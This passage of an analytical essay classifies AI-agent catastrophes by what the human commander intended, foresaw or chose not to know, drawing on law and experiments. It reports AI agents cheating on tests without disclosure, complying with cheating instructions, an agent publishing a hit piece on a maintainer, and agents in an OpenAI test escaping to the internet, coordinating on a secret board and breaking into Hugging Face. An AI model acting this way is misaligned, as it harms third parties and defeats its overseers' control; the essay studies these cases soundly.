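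Much of the reply was about the word "accident". John Wentworth said he usually associated it with an obvious risk that nobody had dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. It was "structural" that sounded to him as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives into a shop. Olivier Coutu answered that road safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is to blame.

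Krueger later explained that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed. If two countries' AI systems wiped out humanity while fighting each other, Byrnes would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse, and the systems would have done what their designers wanted. But he still needed a way to tell newcomers that an AI system might kill everyone even though the people who turned it on did not want that.

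Rob Bensinger suggested asking whether the developers intended the bad outcome. Krueger asked whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or merely knowing that it would follow. He thought that a known side effect is not an accident. The answer for Version B depends on which meaning is used, and nobody in the discussion settled that question.

Evan Murphy proposed replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness" for catastrophic risks from misalignment. Bensinger answered that a researcher who heard about "recklessness risk" might decide that he didn't feel reckless at work and so had nothing to worry about. He added that the terms would encourage people to argue about psychology when they needed to look at the properties of the AI system. Bensinger thought "accident" might be better because it was vaguer, although it sounded too minor for the destruction of a universe. Murphy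 agreed that this was a fair point.

Bensinger's answer is convincing as advice on how to talk to engineers, but weaker as an objection to the legal terms, which do not depend on how anyone feels. A negligent person has failed to notice a risk, so he would not find negligence by examining his own thoughts. Murphy's terms have a different problem in version B, where the trader is certain of the blackout, so "recklessness" understates what she knew.

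### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect holds that it can be permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he does not intend the death and uses no more force than he needs. In a well-known modern example, one bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, and another bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Under the doctrine, the first bomber acts wrongly, but the second may be acting permissibly.

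Joseph Mangan's 1949 formulation has four conditions:

1. The action is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Suppose that in version B the agent plans to sell all the power in the firm's backup batteries to another region, where the price is high, and the trader knows that this will black out the city. She meets the first three conditions, because selling stored power is ordinary, she wants only the profit, and the profit comes from the sale, not from the blackout. She fails the fourth, because a week's profit is not a grave enough reason to let 60 people die or suffer serious injuries. So even for someone who accepts the doctrine, the fact that she didn't intend the harm is not a sufficient defence.

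Some philosophers add a duty to keep the foreseen harm as small as possible. Michael Walzer argues that people who cause such harm must be willing to take on extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce it. If the trader could have prevented the blackout by leaving a tenth of the charge in the batteries, at a cost of $50,000, she failed in this duty too.

A grid operator might foresee just as much harm and still act rightly. If a region's grid is about to collapse, the operator might order an agent to cut off one city to save the rest. He knows that some patients who depend on ventilators at home will probably die, so he warns them, sends generators to as many as he can reach, and restores the power as soon as it is safe. His reason is grave enough if the collapse would have killed far more people. The definition of catastrophe needs to exclude harm that a commander was justified in accepting,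 because otherwise it would put the operator in the same category as the trader.

One well-known weakness of the doctrine is the problem of closeness, the difficulty of separating a person's means from harm that follows almost automatically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution to this problem. If the agent cut a transmission line to push up the price, the trader could claim that she intended the line to fail and foresaw, but did not intend, that homes would lose power. Her claim would not justify her act under the fourth condition, but it might exclude the act from a definition limited to intended harm.

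Critics also complain that the fourth condition is vague and that the justification actually comes from more specific principles. The criticism fits the blackout, where the condemnation depends entirely on how little the trader stood to gain compared with what other people stood to lose.

### Practical certainty and extreme indifference in criminal law

The trader in version B could be guilty of murder under the *Model Penal Code*, which grades killing knowingly the same as killing purposely (H2O, *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*). She killed knowingly only if she was practically certain that people would die, not just that the power would go out.

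According to its official commentary, the code treats killing purposely and killing knowingly alike because both demonstrate indifference to the value of human life. Simons (2014) quotes and disputes this reasoning in *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*. He thinks the two show different faults. Someone who kills on purpose commits herself to bringing about a death, whereas someone who kills knowingly gives far too little weight to other people's rights. He considers both gravely wrong but, other things being equal, thinks killing on purpose is worse.

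The difference still matters because attempt, accomplice liability and treason often require purpose, as Simons notes. If the grid's engineers had kept the power on, prosecutors in many places would have had trouble convicting the trader in version B of attempted murder, although she had been willing to let people die.

A reckless killing is normally manslaughter, a less serious crime than murder. The code makes it murder when the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Lawyers traditionally call this "depraved heart" murder. The usual examples include firing a gun into an occupied house and playing Russian roulette with another person. In *Neitzel v. State*, an Alaska case, the defendant had been firing a rifle close to a woman, perhaps to see how near he could get without hitting her. He was drunk and said he remembered nothing. The court convicted him of second-degree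 murder under a statute with similar wording.

Simons adds the example of a torturer who wants his victim to stay alive so he can keep enjoying the torture. If the victim dies, the torturer neither wanted the death nor was certain of it, yet he seems at least as bad as many people who kill on purpose.

The code does not define extreme indifference. Its commentary, as quoted by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, leaves the jury to decide whether recklessness "can fairly be assimilated to purpose or knowledge". States that divide murder into degrees almost always treat extreme-indifference murder as second-degree, according to the legal treatise *§ 31.05 Murder*. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 19* (2020) proposed the same for Washington, and reserved first-degree murder for premeditated killings done on purpose. Colorado's statute, in H2O's *Homicide*, instead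 makes it first-degree murder to create a grave risk of death out of "universal malice" and extreme indifference to human life generally. That wording suits a blackout, which has no particular target, but "malice" seems too strong for a trader who only wanted to sell electricity.

A test of practical certainty can also treat too many people as knowingly causing harm. Simons notes that anyone who drives 700,000 miles over a lifetime can expect to damage someone's property at least once without being at fault, and that it would be absurd to convict that driver of knowingly destroying it. Similarly, a company that runs ten million AI agents may be practically certain that one will eventually contribute to a death, much as a car manufacturer is about its cars. Simons would generally not presume that such statistical knowledge makes conduct wrong, but he makes an exception for someone who knowingly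 imposes a high and concentrated risk of serious harm on others. The trader's plan fits this exception because it imposes such a risk on one city in one week.

### Knobe's chairman

The *Model Penal Code* defines "intentionally" as "purposely", so under the Code the trader in version B did not cause the blackout intentionally, though most people would probably say she did.

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about the chairman of a company. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps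 the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally.

To check whether the result held beyond companies and pollution, Knobe asked another 42 people about a lieutenant who sends a squad to take a hill. The lieutenant knows that some of the soldiers will die and says he doesn't care. 77% said he had intentionally put them in the line of fire. In a version where the same order happened to move the soldiers out of danger, 70% said he had not done so intentionally.

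Participants also rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame or praise the chairman and the lieutenant deserved. Blame for the harm averaged 4.8 and praise for the benefit 1.4. The more blame or praise people gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional (correlation 0.53). Knobe suggested that this difference might explain why people use the word "intentional" differently for harms and benefits.

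Researchers have replicated the finding many times. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, list replications with other stories, languages and populations, and *The Knobe Effect* also mentions different age groups. Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Moral judgement may be part of what people ordinarily mean by "intentionally". Or people may say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally because they want to condemn him, and denying it would sound like an excuse.

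Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood found support for the second explanation in 2021. Participants in their study tended to agree with a statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserved blame.

Sytsma and colleagues suspected that people were agreeing mainly with the second half. They asked 67 people to rank four statements covering every combination of intention and blame. About 52% put first the statement that the chairman acted intentionally and was to blame, and 21% chose the one that he acted unintentionally but was to blame. Both statements condemned him, so participants could criticise him without calling the harm intentional. In a second study, 250 people agreed that he acted intentionally and was to blame about as strongly when they could rate all four statements as when they saw only that one. These results are good evidence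 that people mean what they say about the chairman.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these results pose a difficulty for the doctrine of double effect. If people call a harm intended partly because they already disapprove of it, the intention cannot fully explain their disapproval.

They also matter to anyone who uses "intentional" in a law or an AI incident database without defining it. Readers would probably count the harm in version B as intentional, like the harm in version A, but might call the deaths in the grid operator's case unintentional, although he foresaw them just as clearly. Knobe's results are weaker evidence about a commander who regrets the harm, because the chairman and the lieutenant both say they don't care.

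### Certain harm and possible harm

Critch and Russell's category of wilful indifference covers both a trader who is certain of a blackout and one who thinks it merely possible. Simons explores this difference through a series of examples, the first two from Claire Finkelstein. In the first, a woman burns down her house for the insurance money, knowing that a man asleep inside will die. He would have left if she had waited an hour. In the second, she believes there is only a 5% chance that he will die, and still refuses to wait.

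Simons judges the first woman more harshly. But he also thinks some people who risk harm are as bad as those who are certain of it, depending on their motives, their alternatives, and whether they tried to reduce the danger. On this approach, a trader who could have kept a reserve in the batteries for $50,000 and didn't bother is worse than one who had no other way to save her firm.

Taking a small risk of harming people can show more contempt for them than causing a certain harm. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing* (Antill, 2025) adapts a formula from accident law to show why. If a person takes a benefit worth *B* despite a probability *P* of causing harm, she values avoiding that harm at no more than *B* divided by *P*. Suppose one trader accepts a blackout that is certain to harm 60 people in exchange for an extra $3 million. She values their safety at no more than $3 million,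 or $50,000 each. Another trader accepts a 1% chance of the same blackout for an extra $6,000. She values their safety at no more than $600,000, or $10,000 each.

Antill goes further and argues that a callous person who kills recklessly can deserve more punishment than a reluctant person who kills on purpose. Antill compares Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck, with women who killed abusive partners because they saw no other escape. The women would have taken another way out if they had found one, while someone who doesn't care about a death has no reason to look for an alternative.

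Simons warns against reducing blame to the value a person places on a life. The torturer in his example values his victim's survival, but for terrible reasons. The formula also measures only the trader's attitude, not how dangerous her plan is. If both traders judge the odds correctly, the certain blackout has 60 expected casualties and the 1% risk has 0.6. The first trader is therefore a far greater threat to the city, even though the second may be the worse person.

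Feelings that don't change what a person does are a poor guide too. Simons argues that a reckless driver's guilt should not depend on whether he hopes his victim will survive or feels remorse afterwards. A trader who dreads the blackout but empties the batteries anyway should therefore be classed with one who doesn't care. Otherwise, commanders could avoid the label by expressing regret to their agents. Her efforts to reduce the harm are better evidence, and her instructions to the agent would show whether she asked it to keep some power in reserve.

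A catastrophe belongs with intended ones if the commander was practically certain that her command would cause unjustified harm. She chose a plan that included the deaths, and the agent was as likely to cause them as if she had wanted them. The two kinds may need different prevention. A large enough fine could persuade the trader in version B to keep the reserve, but the trader in version A would look for another way to black out the city.

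Harm that the commander foresees only as possible is harder to classify. A trader who thinks there is an even chance of a mass-casualty blackout, and takes that risk to save a trivial sum, is hard to distinguish morally from one who is certain it will happen. If she thinks the chance is 1%, the two are much less alike, even if her attitude is just as bad. German and Dutch law group some reckless people with intentional wrongdoers if they "accepted" the risk, but Simons calls that criterion notoriously vague. He describes a study by Francis Shen and colleagues in which ordinary people could reliably tell purpose from knowledge and recklessness from negligence, but not knowledge from recklessness. A definition could avoid relying on that last distinction by covering any substantial and unjustified risk of mass harm that the commander recognised and could easily have reduced.

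Bob would probably fall outside such a definition. He only suspects what will happen, and a commenter on Grace's post pointed out that he cannot choose between the two futures, because other people will buy the systems even if he doesn't. He might gladly sign an agreement to ban the systems if everyone else did. Protecting the future would take a rule that bound all customers like Bob, whereas the trader in version B could have prevented the blackout by herself with one message to her agent.

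## Harm the commander avoids finding out about

In version C of the blackout case, the trader suspects that something is wrong with her agent's plan and arranges not to hear any more about it.

An AI agent makes it easy for a commander to avoid finding out about harm. A trader can give the agent a goal, let it choose the method, and check only the profit. If the agent earns that profit by sabotaging the power grid, she collects it without having ordered the sabotage or seen it happen. A human employee would be harder to use this way, because he would probably want her explicit backing before doing something that could send him to prison.

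Companies have already profited from software that pursued a broad goal by dubious means. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions ride-sharing algorithms that urged drivers to move so that a false shortage would push up fares. It also mentions a rental-pricing algorithm, marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price", that unlawfully fixed prices. A landlord could benefit from such an algorithm without asking for price-fixing.

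### Choosing not to know

*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) showed that people will avoid information in order to be selfish. In the basic version of the experiment, a player could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three quarters chose the even split.

In another version, the player did not know what the stranger would get. Taking the $6 was as likely to help the stranger as to hurt him, and the player could click a button to find out which, for free. About 44% of players didn't click. When taking the $6 would hurt the stranger, fewer than 40% of players chose the even split.

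Another version of the experiment divided responsibility between two players, who chose at the same time. The third person lost out only if both chose the selfish option. According to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), each player was then much more likely to choose selfishly. Two partners in a trading firm are in a similar position if each could have asked about the agent's plan.

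In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the results on hidden information in a double-blind experiment, in which the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. This suggests that people avoid information to protect their opinion of themselves, not only their reputation.

Across many experiments of this kind, about 40% of participants passed up information they could easily have had. Some of them may simply not have been interested, so an unread report is weak evidence of a guilty motive. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, 22.5% of participants stayed ignorant when dividing money between themselves and a charity, but so did 20.4% when their own money was not at stake and they had to choose between fairness and efficiency, and 13.5% when there was nothing to trade off.

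An experiment with real $10,000 loans comes closer to the trader's situation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and could see an AI system's predictions of who would default. When explanations showed that the system penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants became more likely to overrule it. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. The trader in version C similarly reads the profit figure but not the plan.

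### Cheating through an agent

Köbis and colleagues tested whether vague instructions encourage cheating. Each of 597 participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had to instruct a simple computer program to do it.

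| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Rules | Told the agent what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the agent | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the agent. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

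The 15% figure is close to what chance would produce. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the "accuracy" end counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have had about a 14% chance of counting as honest. However, Köbis and colleagues also compared the size of the false reports, and their main findings held.

The participants probably knew what they were asking for. When Köbis and colleagues showed the three sets of examples to other people, the most common prediction about each set was correct. The dial and the examples gave participants deniability, since nobody had to write "report a six when I roll a two". In that respect, many of the participants who cheated were more like the trader in version B than the one in version C.

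People who wrote instructions in ordinary language cheated less than those who used the dial. The 390 participants who wrote instructions described about a quarter of them as asking for cheating. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people. The trader also gives her orders in ordinary language, so this lower rate may be the better comparison, although her order, like a dial setting, specifies only a goal.

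The larger difference was in how human and AI agents responded. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to 975 people, who could earn money by following them, and to four language models. They then repeated the test with a task in which participants declared their earnings and a 35% tax went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, and the models with roughly 60 to 95%. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%.

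Warnings to the models helped, but their wording and position mattered. A general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness had little effect on three of the four models in the die-roll task. The most effective message was "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances", added to the end of the participant's own instructions. A deployer would have to write such a prohibition in advance for each kind of wrongdoing, which is difficult when the commander has left the method open.

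A commander may be able to get dishonest results by choosing a dishonest agent, without telling it to be dishonest. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports, and they preferred dishonest agents. They were more likely to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Similarly, a trader could choose the agent with the best profits and never ask how it made them.

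### Later tests

Developers have replaced all four of those models. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) evaluated 44 newer and older model versions on coding tasks that conflicted with an accompanying test. Agents cheated in 64.4% of 2,640 attempts, nearly always by writing a special case into the code. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 cheated every time. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 1.7% of attempts, and the three Claude 5.5 models never did.

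The tests also recorded whether the agent disclosed the conflict. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 70% of its attempts and disclosed the conflict in 77%, so its user would often have had a warning to read or ignore. GPT-5 never disclosed it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents impossible coding tasks and found that they clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of the cases where they cheated. A commander who receives no warning and suspects nothing is in version D, even if she would not have cared.

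Delegating to AI does not always make people more selfish. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people treated another player no worse when they knew that player had delegated a decision to a language model than when the model had taken over at random. According to RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, people made more generous choices through an AI agent in one game and cooperated less in three others. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* found that people who delegated were more likely to contribute to a public good. The problem in the die-roll experiments seems to be the combination of a vague order and a profit from cheating, rather than delegation itself.

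### From cents to catastrophes

These experiments cannot show how many traders would ignore signs of a coming blackout. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the die rolls, and nobody could get hurt or go to prison. Cheating in the die-roll task predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices, but those are also small wrongs.

Larger stakes could change the results in either direction. Most people would presumably look harder if they thought 60 people might die. But a trader who stood to make $3 million might have a much stronger reason to look away than someone playing for a small sum. None of these experiments varied the stakes enough to show which effect is stronger.

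People would plausibly still find it easier to profit from wrongdoing when they don't have to spell it out. Even if very few would do so when lives were at risk, one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 100,000 traders used capable agents and one in 10,000 would ignore a serious warning, that would be ten traders.

### Wilful blindness in law

The US Supreme Court set out a test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). According to the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling its copies to an American company.

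SEB had to show that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging patent infringement. By eight votes to one, the Court held that wilful blindness was enough, and that it has two requirements:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

A lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk as enough. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it required neither a high probability nor any active effort to avoid the truth. The Court still ruled against Pentalpha, because it could think of no reason for the company to hide the copying from its lawyer except to be able to claim ignorance later.

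The case was civil, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. The test is narrower than the *Model Penal Code*'s rule, which lacks the second requirement.

In version C the trader meets the second requirement, because she arranged to hear no more. Whether she meets the first depends on what she suspected. If she thought the agent would very probably sabotage the grid, she was wilfully blind to the sabotage. If she thought there was a 20% chance, she was reckless at most. If she suspected only that the agent was breaking a minor trading rule, she was not wilfully blind to the sabotage.

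A commander who meets both requirements might still not count as knowing that people would die. The test covers knowledge of facts, such as whether the agent's plan includes opening the grid's breakers. The deaths are a later result, and under the *Model Penal Code* a person knowingly causes a result only if she is practically certain it will follow. Prosecutors might therefore be able to prove that the trader knew about the sabotage but have to charge her with a reckless killing.

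Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented in *Global-Tech*. He argued that wilful blindness is not knowledge, since a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that the two are always equally blameworthy. He asked whether a lawyer who knowingly helps a client lie in court is no worse than one who avoids finding out that the client is lying, and suggested that the blame for wilful blindness might depend on the person's reasons for staying ignorant.

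In the blackout case, the trader's reason for closing her agent's report matters. She might close it because it contains a competitor's confidential bids, which she has no right to see. She should then ask somebody else to read it. A trader who closes it because she fears the truth would cost her the profit has no such excuse, and if she expects a blackout, she is hard to distinguish morally from the trader in version B.

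### Signs that a commander chose not to look

Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. An agent's records may show what it reported, when the commander changed its settings and what she wrote next.

The timing of a change to an agent's alerts can be evidence that the commander is avoiding bad news. If the agent warns at 3:10 that its next step could overload a transmission line, and the trader turns off its safety alerts at 3:14 but keeps the profit updates, she is probably avoiding bad news. If the firm had installed the agent with the alerts already off, we could infer little about her from their absence. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) gives a similar example of a senior manager who tells a compliance team to run no new checks on customers until the next audit. If the firm turns out to have processed illegal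 payments, the order is arguably evidence of wilful blindness, because the firm could have run the checks and chose not to.

Unread warnings are weaker evidence that a trader avoided the truth, since she may get hundreds of messages a day. Under *Global-Tech*, she must have done something to avoid it, although the Court also cited an appeals court decision that counted an intentional failure to investigate as avoidance. Setting up a filter to delete every message containing the word "grid" would be much stronger evidence.

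A vague order after a refusal can be the most damaging evidence against a commander. Suppose the agent writes that it has stopped because the only profitable plan it can find would endanger the power supply. The trader replies, "Use your judgement. I don't need the details." She now knows what the agent is likely to do if it carries on. A reasonable person might even read her reply as permission. If so, she has commanded the plan and can no longer claim that version C describes her case.

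The trader could also imitate Pentalpha by asking a second agent to review the plan but showing it only the pages about buying and selling contracts. A favourable review would count against her, because she had kept the dangerous part from the reviewer.

### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the software, rejected it. The agent responded by linking to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) reported on February 12.

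The agent's operator, who was both its deployer and its commander, later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" meant to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It ran on models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. When the agent told the operator about comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

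The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for another six days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* also quotes an apology to Shambaugh that begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

A personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when right and not to be an asshole. The agent was allowed to edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines were added.

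If this account is true, the operator is better described as negligent before the attack than as wilfully blind to it. "Don't ask me" is an instruction to be left alone, but nothing shows that the operator thought an attack on Shambaugh highly probable. The operator's conduct in the six days after the attack is harder to excuse, because by then the operator had heard about the agent's conduct and could have turned the agent off.

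The account may not be true, since the operator is anonymous and nobody outside has seen the agent's full records. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The harm was tiny compared with that of a blackout, but the case shows how little attention a person may give an agent that can publish anything.

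### Whether a commander can be expected to look

Nobody can read everything an agent does. An agent may take thousands of steps an hour, and a commander who had to check them all would save no time by using it. If every unread record counted as wilful blindness, almost everyone who used an agent would be guilty of it.

The doctrine avoids this result by requiring a strong suspicion and a deliberate effort to avoid the truth. A trader who samples one step in a hundred and finds nothing wrong is not wilfully blind to the other ninety-nine. She may still have a duty to look more closely when more is at stake, and she could be negligent if she doesn't.

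Such a duty could grow with the size of the possible harm. As a rough rule, looking is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the chance that looking would prevent it. Suppose an hour spent reading the agent's plan costs the trader $500 of her time. She thinks there is a 1% chance that the plan will cause a blackout with $700 million in damage, and a 10% chance that reading it would reveal the problem in time. The hour is then worth $700,000, even before counting the 60 people. If the agent were ordering office supplies and could waste at most $2,000, the hour would be worth $2 at the same odds.

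She doesn't have to do all the reading herself. She could tell the agent to stop before any step that affects the physical grid, or have a second agent check the plan. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, had models decide whether to launch systems in areas such as healthcare and cybersecurity, and let them read a safety report first. OpenAI's o3 read the report 15% of the time when the possible harm was negligible and 89% when it was high. Claude Opus 4.8 read it at least 85% of the time at every level of possible harm.

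In 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when doing so carried no penalty and created no further duties. When inspecting lost them 60 points and a successful launch earned 100, the inspection rate fell to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. A deployer who wants an agent to check for danger should therefore keep the penalty for checking low or make checking compulsory.

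A commander also cannot rely entirely on the agent's own summary, because agents in the coding tests often cheated without clearly explaining the problem. If a plan could black out a city, she needs a check that does not depend on the agent's honesty, such as an alert from the grid operator.

A duty to look could discourage commanders from looking if it made those who read their agents' reports easier to convict than those who never opened them. The doctrine of wilful blindness removes part of the incentive to avoid the reports, because a commander who strongly suspects the truth gains no legal protection by avoiding it. The doctrine does not cover a commander who takes so little interest in her agent that she never becomes suspicious.

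## Harm the commander did not foresee

In version D of the blackout case, the trader has no idea that her agent will cause a blackout. Whether she is to blame depends on why she doesn't know.

Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the harm. Suppose the agent sells power from the firm's batteries, as it does every evening, and an undiscovered fault in a substation turns a small dip in supply into a blackout. The trader who allowed the sale has done nothing wrong, because an experienced and careful trader would have allowed it too.

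She may instead have missed something obvious. The forecast was for record cold, and that morning the grid operator had emailed every battery owner asking them to keep some power in reserve, but she never opened the email. She isn't wilfully blind, because she suspected nothing, but a reasonable trader reads messages from the grid operator. Her lapse is negligent in the everyday sense, though perhaps not gross enough to count as negligence under the *Model Penal Code*.

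The agent may also have hidden the danger. For example, it might sabotage a transmission line and call the step "congestion management" in a report that the commander reads carefully. Such concealment doesn't always excuse her. If she had already caught the agent misdescribing its work twice that month, she should have stopped relying on its reports.

An agent can leave a danger out of its report simply because nobody asked about side effects. The trader is then just as ignorant as if the agent had hidden the danger. Asking about side effects would fix the omission, but a deceptive agent could answer falsely.

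### What the commander knew and what the agent could know

The agent may be able to predict a harm that the trader can't, or the other way round. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | The agent had the information | The agent lacked the information |
|---|---|---|
| The commander knew | The trader orders the agent to black out the city | The trader tells the agent that the grid is a simulation, though it is real |
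| The commander did not know | The agent has read the grid operator's request for a reserve, and the trader has not | A hidden fault in a substation turns an ordinary sale into a blackout |

An agent has the information if the facts needed to predict the harm are in its instructions or in something it has read, even if it did not draw the right conclusion from them. This is easier to check than what an agent "knows", because its records show what it read. But an agent may read millions of words, and nobody could fairly expect it to connect every pair of facts in them. A practical test is to give a copy of the agent the same material and ask it whether the plan will hurt anyone. If the copy answers yes, the agent had the information.

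When both the commander and the agent have the information, the agent does not need to inform the commander and should refuse. When only the commander has it, she may be using the agent as an innocent tool, as spies did in September 2025 when they told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms. Version C falls between the two rows because the trader suspects something but does not know it.

OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular, a security company, told OpenAI's models to find hidden information in a simulated network and said they had no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, apparently without Irregular's knowledge, and the target's made-up name happened to match a real website's address. One model attacked the website, mistaking it for part of the exercise. The risk was still foreseeable, because someone could have tested the connection beforehand or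 checked whether the name was in use.

In the remaining combination, the agent can predict the harm but the commander cannot. This is the hardest case because the commander doesn't know there is anything to prevent, and the agent, which could prevent the harm, cannot be held accountable. Two incidents in July 2026 came close to this case. Neither was a catastrophe, but both show what agents do with information their commanders lack.

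### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet. Nobody asked the agents to do anything to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

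The agents reached the internet on July 8 and began looking for answers to the test. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems, ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day and announced its involvement on July 21.

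OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in to four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their secret message board. Most of the agents had already got the right flag by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found its flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

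The agents had plenty of information about what they were doing. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Some agents found the message board and declined to join, and one of them called the activity "clearly unethical".

OpenAI's staff did not know that the agents were attacking another company, but they had received warnings about the agents' behaviour. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents getting onto the internet against the rules. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, and they linked it to the message board, but the on-call responders advised that they didn't need to stop the test. On July 5 staff found that someone or something had taken over an internal software service. They took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. The agents got back onto the internet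 a day later.

By July 7, another escape was foreseeable. An attack on an outside company was harder to predict, although an agent that cheats and has internet access may well look for answers on other people's computers. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signs should have led to an earlier response. Before the incident, it was already monitoring agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in this test. Failing to use an available precaution is common evidence of negligence. OpenAI found that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that finding does not cover earlier versions, so it is less certain how much the monitoring available at the time would have helped.

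Some outside experts also thought the precautions were familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the incident's lessons, such as isolating any system that executes code, were already known, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring". He said the break-in and incidents at other organisations had different causes, but that in each case nobody was monitoring the agents.

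But negligence may not be enough for a hacking conviction. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Marcus Hutchins, a security expert but not a lawyer, said that the offence is to hack a website "knowingly", and that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

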